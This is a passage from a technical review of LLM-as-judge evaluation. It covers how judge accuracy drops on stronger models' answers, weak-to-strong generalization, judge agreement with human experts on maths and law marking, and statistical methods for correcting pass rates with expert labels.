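Across three training methods, judges trained on weak models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate when judging strong models' answers than when judging weak models' answers. Singh and colleagues attribute this drop to the strong models' answers being different in kind from those the judges were trained on. But judges without any training also were 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on strong models' answers, so part of the drop is probably because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot.

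The gain from retraining is better evidence that the training answers matter, because it comes from comparing judges on the same test. On strong models' answers, judges trained on strong models' answers beat those trained on weak models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On weak models' answers, the judges trained on strong models' answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the others. These results favor training on the strong models' newer answers when a developer has to choose.

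Training an old judge a little more on new answers would take less compute than training a new one. But when Singh and colleagues tested this on strong models' answers, the updated judges were 3.7 to 4.3 points less accurate than judges trained on such answers from the start, and two of the three had gained less than a point over the old judge. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that updating removes most of the need to train a new judge. The extra training was brief, so a longer update might do better.

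Judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training, by up to 10.2 points for Mistral-24B. They may have partly learned the solutions to the training questions, which would help them grade new answers to those questions. Accuracy fell less on multiple-choice knowledge questions than in mathematics, both for strong models' answers and for new questions.

These results matter for training because the model improves while the judge stays the same. A judge that assesses the model's answers accurately at the start of a run may become unreliable before the end.

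### Weak-to-strong training

A weak model can also supervise a stronger one by labelling examples for it to learn from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They first trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labelled new examples, and a large model, the student, learned from those labels alone. To measure how well the large model could do, they trained another copy of it on correct labels and called that copy's performance the ceiling.

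The main measure is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model. A student that only matches its teacher has recovered none of it.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every case. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of it when the teacher was only slightly smaller, but almost none with the smallest teachers.

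The third task is the closest to LLM judging. The teacher predicted which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, and the student, a reward model, learned from those predictions. Here students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

A student can beat its teacher because a large model already has much of the ability it needs, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. Rewarding students for confidence in their own answers, even when those answers contradicted the label, reduced copying further. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

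But students do learn some of their teacher's mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student reward models' accuracy often rose at first and then fell before they had seen every label once. With unlimited data, a student that only fits the labels would copy its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of language models that found the same pattern, in which adding labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

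Burns and colleagues also warn that their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Their student models were pretrained on much human-level work, whereas nobody can supply examples of superhuman work. A future model may also be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make human mistakes easy for it to copy.

### When the weak labels err systematically

How much a student can gain depends on the kind of mistakes its teacher makes, as well as how many. Suppose a teacher labels yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. If its mistakes are random, most labels for every kind of question are still correct, and a student that learns the general pattern can be right almost always. If the teacher instead mislabels every question containing a negation, and a fifth of the questions contain one, a student that learns the pattern in the labels perfectly will repeat those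 mistakes and also be right only 80% of the time. The second case is more worrying because LLM judges make many systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers.

Theoretical work supports this distinction. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, in a statistical model, that training on biased labels doesn't lead to the correct answers, however much data is used. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example in which two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The results differ because the student learns the teachers' largest errors if it can represent them and filters them out if it can't.

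A student can outperform its teacher even when the teacher makes systematic errors. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers that rely on misleading clues. For example, a teacher trained on photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts may judge the animal by the background. The paper's mathematical model assumes that the student separates the animal from the background better than the teacher does. Given enough labels, the student in this model always beats the teacher if unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in the teacher's and the student's data. If they aren't, the student may fail to improve on the teacher however many labels it gets, and its gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Image classification experiments gave consistent results, and retraining the student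 on the examples it was most confident about helped.

Students can also learn patterns that help only on the teacher's kind of data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on preference labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then tested them on other datasets about the same quality, such as harmlessness. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the original dataset but by only 0.52 points on another. A method designed to improve the labels gained 9.95 points on a new dataset but lost 15.67 on the original. The researchers' own method, which keeps the student's internal representations close to what they were before training, gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained this way scored 2.61 points below its teacher on a new dataset.

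The same study shows that the performance gap recovered can be misleading. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap, which can happen when the ceiling is barely above the teacher's score, because even a small gain is then a large percentage of the gap. The measure is informative only when the gap is large compared with the noise in the scores.

One remedy, used in *Trust Functions* (2026), is to train only on labels that are probably correct. Labels from a judge that has read a debate might also contain fewer mistakes. But with either approach, the developer still needs to know where the teacher goes wrong. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the teachers' labels are exactly the same, but the student should rely more on the first teacher in one situation and on the second teacher in the other. The developer can't distinguish these situations using the labels alone, and so needs some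 correct answers. In their model, the number of correct answers needed depends on the number of teachers being compared and does not grow with the complexity of the student. The proof covers only students that learn in a simple, linear way, which large language models generally don't.

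## Judges checked against human experts, and how to correct their scores

An LLM judge can be checked against correct answers on multiple-choice questions and against tests on programs. For a student's proof or a draft court judgment, the best available standard is usually an expert's mark, and few researchers collect one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge checked it against human judgment.

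### Students' solutions, legal exams and office work

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten student solutions to 14 high-school exam problems on topics such as derivatives and conic sections. Experts marked them step by step. Four LLM judges then marked each student's work using the problem and a reference solution with a marking scheme. For comparison, models of varying ability played the part of a student and wrote another 224 solutions to the same problems, which experts marked in the same way.

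| Judge | Same mark as expert: students | Same mark as expert: models | Off by 2+ points: students | Off by 2+ points: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Ambiguity in the marking scheme explains little of this. When a second person marked 50 of the students' solutions, the two humans gave the same mark 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

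The judges were also well equipped for the mathematics, since leading models solve nearly all high-school problems and these judges were given the solution. In experiments with right-or-wrong verdicts, judges spotted the errors of weak solvers most easily. The students here were probably much weaker at mathematics than the judges, yet the judges still marked their work badly. Giving partial credit evidently takes a skill that a judge can lack even if it can solve nearly all the problems and has the answer key.

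Mao and colleagues suggest that students make more varied mistakes than models do. A small language model was much worse at predicting the next step in students' faulty reasoning than in models', with average scores of 0.11 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the style of the solutions did not close the gap, so wording is probably not the main cause.

The researchers also examined the 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26, the judge and the expert disagreed about how heavily to penalise an error. The judge often gave credit for later steps that built on a wrong calculation, while the expert did not. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

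Some of the disagreements about penalties may come from different marking conventions. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that German law forbids examiners to penalise a mistake again in the steps that follow from it. A judge that applied this rule in *RealMath-Eval* would disagree with the experts' marking, even though it would be right in a German law exam. A marking scheme that states which rule applies might remove many of these errors.

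LLM judges have also disagreed with human examiners on a law exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B on the exam that qualifies lawyers to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. The models did acceptably on 50 multiple-choice questions about the law, but the official examining committee passed none of them on the second part, in which candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a case. LLM judges also graded the answers, and their assessments often differed from the committee's. The sample is small, with three models, one exam and one committee.

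When an LLM judge disagrees with one examiner or committee, the disagreement is hard to interpret because experts also disagree with each other. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. In a 1968 study of 17 American law professors, the reliability of grades was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17.

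These figures limit how well any judge can appear to do. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the highest possible correlation with a set of grades is the square root of their reliability. A judge that always gave the average grade of a very large number of professors would have a correlation of 0.76 with one professor's grades and 0.98 with the average of all 17. Nagl notes that studies of legal judges rarely report how far the human graders agreed. The survey also finds that writing a rubric for the specific task is the most effective way to increase agreement between judges and human graders, although attorneys ranked legal work more accurately by comparing pairs than by scoring with rubrics.

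In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the results to the standard they expect of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. A follow-up a few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. The models also wrongly preferred their own output to better human work, although a strong model is often right to prefer its own answer on questions it can solve. The same gap in ability may explain both results, since a model that could see what its report lacked might have fixed it before submitting it.

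### Cases that are hard for people and cases that are hard for judges

People and models may find different cases difficult, which matters to a developer with a limited budget who wants to send the difficult cases to human experts and leave the easy ones to the judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) studied this possibility using 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open models (0.8 to 14 billion parameters) rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article.

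Some raters are stricter than others, and high marks are harder to get on some criteria. The researchers allowed for this with a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It predicts how likely a rater is to give a score of c + 1 instead of c:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − strictness of the criterion − threshold between c and c + 1

They fitted the formula separately to the people and to the models. They defined the hardness of a case, meaning one summary on one criterion, as the average distance between the actual and predicted ratings. If the formula predicts a 4 from every rater, but half give a 2 and the rest give a 4, the hardness is 1.

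People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good (correlation 0.37) but hardly at all about which cases were hard (0.15). The researchers called a case hard for a group if its difficulty was above that group's median. By this definition, 1,494 of the 6,400 cases (23%) were easy for people and hard for models, close to the 25% expected if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated.

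Consistency was hard for the models more often than for people (75% of cases versus 51%), but coherence was hard for the models less often (35% versus 57%). Rating consistency means checking each claim against the article, while coherence is more a matter of overall impression.

Hardness here means how hard the ratings were to predict, so a case counts as easy even if every judge overlooks the same false claim and gives the expected score. The hardness figures are noisy because each is based on 8 people or 17 models, and noise weakens a correlation. But noise alone wouldn't make consistency harder for models and coherence harder for people. The mismatch also remained when the researchers kept only the three expert raters and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for hardness. The study included no frontier models,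 which may be much better at checking claims against an article.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested newer judges on questions that few people could answer. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, then gave ten reasoning models the questions and correct answers and had them grade the responses. Each judge used three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 set-ups. Even these questions were easy to grade with the correct answers provided. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and lowering the reasoning effort didn't change it.

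The exceptions were 47 items that the researchers call ambiguous, on which average accuracy was 64.4%. These made up 8% of the items and accounted for 79% of all errors. Rewriting the prompt barely changed accuracy on them, which ranged from 61.8% to 66.3% across the three prompts. Changing the judge mattered far more, with Gemini 3.7 Flash right on 33.7% of the ambiguous items and gpt-oss-120b on 81.4%.

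Part of the drop comes from how the researchers defined the groups. An item counted as ambiguous if fewer than 90% of the 60 set-ups gave the same verdict, so accuracy on these items could not be very high. People decided the correct verdict only for the ambiguous items. For the rest, the majority verdict counted as correct, so a mistake shared by nearly all the judges would be scored as correct, and 96.5% may be too high. The researchers also didn't measure whether people found the same 47 items difficult. Still, disagreement among several judges is a cheap way to find items that need an expert.

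The same study includes an easier task, rating how positive or toxic a sentence is on a scale from 1 to 7. The judges' average scores differed from those of paid volunteers by only 0.07 points for positivity and 0.16 for toxicity. Averaging the scores of three models reduced these differences by 37% and 35%, because some models rated too high and others too low.

### Correcting the pass rate

Often a developer only needs to know what share of a model's answers is correct, not which ones. In that case the judge can make many mistakes, as long as the developer knows how often it makes each kind. The pass rate that a judge reports depends on the true pass rate and on the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR). Solving that relation for the true pass rate gives

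true pass rate = (reported rate − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.6, and a model's true pass rate is 30%. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers (27% of all answers) and 40% of the wrong ones (28% of all answers), so it reports a pass rate of 55%. The correction gives (0.55 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.3, the true pass rate.

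Now suppose the developer uses the same judge on a stronger model, whose mistakes are more convincing. Judges' TNR falls as the judged model gets stronger. If it falls to 0.3 on new, harder questions where the true pass rate is again 30%, the judge accepts 76% of the answers (27% that are correct and 49% that are wrong). The old correction gives (0.76 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.72, so the developer would believe the model is right 72% of the time when the true rate is 30%. Collecting more verdicts would only make the wrong figure more precise. With the new TNR, the formula gives (0.76 − 0.7) / 0.2 = 0.3, but the developer can only find the new TNR by having experts mark some of the new model's answers.

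The correction also magnifies errors. A two-point error in the reported rate becomes four points when the formula divides by 0.5, and ten points when it divides by 0.2. A different prompt can change the two rates even if accuracy stays the same. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, a longer prompt lowered average accuracy only from 96.6% to 96.0%, but the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81% to 52%.

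If the TPR and TNR are the same for every model, and the judge is better than chance, an uncorrected score still puts the models in the right order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, simulated a judge that gave the correct answer to 60% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and chose a wrong option at random for the rest. This judge ranked ten leading models almost perfectly. Llama-3-70B answered 79% of the questions correctly but got the ranking badly wrong, because its mistakes were not random.

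In the worst case, a judge completely reverses the ranking of models. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and accepts only answers that match its own. One model gets those 80 and 5 others right, and a better model gets those 80 and 15 others right. The judge gives the first model a score of 95, because they agree on the 80 questions and on the 15 they both get wrong. The better model scores only 85, because it shares just 5 wrong answers with the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens for any set of models that are right on every yes-or-no question the judge gets right.

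### How many expert labels a judge can save

A developer who has experts mark a random sample of each model's answers doesn't have to assume that the error rates carry over. The simplest way to combine the experts' labels with the judge's verdicts is prediction-powered inference:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the labelled answers

Suppose a judge passes 75% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts grade 200 of those answers and pass 32%, while the judge passes 77% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on this model is therefore about 45 points too high, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 75 − 45 = 30%. Researchers usually multiply both of the judge's percentages by a weight that shrinks towards zero if the judge is uninformative, so that the estimate is no less precise than one from the expert labels alone.

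The Rogan–Gladen formula can waste labels by comparison. Suppose experts mark 100 answers from the model with a 30% pass rate, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9, a TNR of 0.6 and can score an unlimited number of answers. The labels alone estimate the pass rate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Weighted prediction-powered inference reduces this to 4.1. Using the same 100 labels to estimate the TPR and TNR and then applying the formula gives a standard error of about 8.8. The formula makes most sense when the error rates come from a larger set of earlier labels, but then the developer has to trust that those rates still hold.

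The gain from the judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. (In the solver model the same letter stood for the shared-error rate.) With unlimited verdicts, the number of labels needed for a given precision falls by the share

ρ² = x(1 − x)(TPR + TNR − 1)² / (R(1 − R))

where x is the true pass rate and R is the rate the judge reports. In the example ρ² is 0.21. Getting the standard error down to two points takes 525 labels without the judge and 414 with it. If the TNR drops to 0.3, ρ² is 0.05 and the developer needs 501.

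Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, however many verdicts it gives. More precisely, if A is the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the experts, and A is at least 0.5 and at most the model's accuracy x, then ρ² is at most 0.5.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that no other method could use the verdicts better. The developer doesn't know x, the TPR or the TNR. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, sets a minimum for the variance of any unbiased estimate (one that is right on average), and weighted prediction-powered inference reaches that minimum.

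The second part shows that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The paper does this with calculus, but an argument it uses for judges that output probabilities also gives a shorter proof:

1. Imagine guessing whether an answer is correct from the judge's verdict alone. There are four possible rules. Following the verdict is right with probability A, and reversing it with probability 1 − A. Always guessing "correct" is right with probability x, and always guessing "wrong" with probability 1 − x.
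2. Since x is at least A and A is at least 0.5, always guessing "correct" is the best rule. Even an answer that the judge rejects is therefore at least as likely to be right as wrong.
3. Let r be the probability that an answer is correct, given the verdict. It is at least ½ for both verdicts. The average variance that remains once the verdict is known is the average of r(1 − r), which is at least half the average of 1 − r, or (1 − x)/2.
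4. Before the verdict, the variance was x(1 − x). The share that remains is at least 1/(2x), which is at least one half. The judge can therefore explain at most half of the variance, and this share is ρ².

A model with a 90% pass rate and a judge with a TPR of 0.88 and a TNR of 0.6 meet the conditions, because the judge agrees with the experts on 85% of the answers. But about 64% of the answers the judge rejects are correct, and using it saves only 15% of the labels, far less than half.

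The theorem compares the judge's accuracy at judging with the model's accuracy at the task. For yes-or-no questions, the judge's accuracy at judging equals its own solve rate. But where checking is easier than solving, a judge with a low solve rate can agree with the experts more often than the model is right, and then the limit does not apply. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can save at most three-quarters of the labels. The proof also assumes that the experts label a random sample, and choosing which answers to label might save somewhat more.

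In practice, judges usually saved less than half of the labels. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU, another question-answering test and MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. Using the probability that the judge gave each answer saved more labels. With this method, Llama-3.1-405B saved slightly more than half when judging the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B, but less than half when judging the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

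### Methods that assume more about the judge

The limit exists because the developer has to learn the judge's error rates afresh for every model. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show how much easier the problem would be if the rates were known. The variance would then be that of the labels alone divided by

1 + ρ² · (number of extra verdicts per label)

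With a ρ² of 0.21 and 20 verdicts per label, this is about 5, and it keeps growing with more verdicts. But if the assumed rates are wrong, collecting more data won't correct the estimate, as in the case where a true 30% became 72%. When a model rarely fails, nearly all its answers are correct, so an error in the assumed rate at which the judge rejects correct answers does the most harm.

Shen and colleagues use the labelled answers to calculate a plausible range for each error rate, then find the combination of pass rate and error rates within those ranges that best fits all the labels and verdicts. If the judge accepts 27 of 30 correct answers, for example, the range for its TPR is roughly 81% to 94%. The range narrows with more labels. Shen and colleagues accept a small bias in return for less random error, so the theorem on unbiased estimates doesn't cover their method.

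The improvement was modest, with mean squared error up to about 9% lower than with the best existing methods of the same kind in tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses. A version that estimates separate error rates for the judge's more and less confident verdicts lowered the error by up to about 30%. Both versions helped most when labels were scarce. They assume that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same model and are equally typical of it. In the main tests, the judge was at least ten times the size of the judged model, so the results provide little evidence about judging a model stronger than the judge.

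Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that, without expert labels, a judge's right-or-wrong verdicts can be enough to rank models but not to find their true pass rates. The ranking requires a judge that is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. If a judge's error rates differ only for its own answers, ranking is still possible with at least two such judges and four models.

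The ranking can be wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the models it scores. With a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.6, a model with a true pass rate of 40% gets a reported rate of 60%. If a second model has a true pass rate of 30% but makes more convincing mistakes, which lower the TNR to 0.3, it gets a reported rate of 76% and ranks higher.

With three or more possible scores, even constant error rates are not enough. Suppose a judge gives 100 answers from each of two models a score of 1, 2 or 3:

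| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, judge's scores | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Model B, judge's scores | 32 | 30 | 38 | 2.06 |
| Model A, if the judge is too strict | 0 | 80 | 20 | 2.20 |
| Model B, if the judge is too strict | 22 | 40 | 38 | 2.16 |

If the judge's scores are accurate, model B is better. But the judge would give the same scores if it gave a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2. The true scores would then be those in the last two rows, and model A would be better. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, so more verdicts from the judge can't show which is right.

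Vossler and colleagues therefore have the developer state in advance which error rates are plausible and how much they may vary between models. A Bayesian calculation then gives a range of possible ranks for each model, and the developer can repeat it with other assumptions to see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the developer needs experts to mark some of the models' answers.
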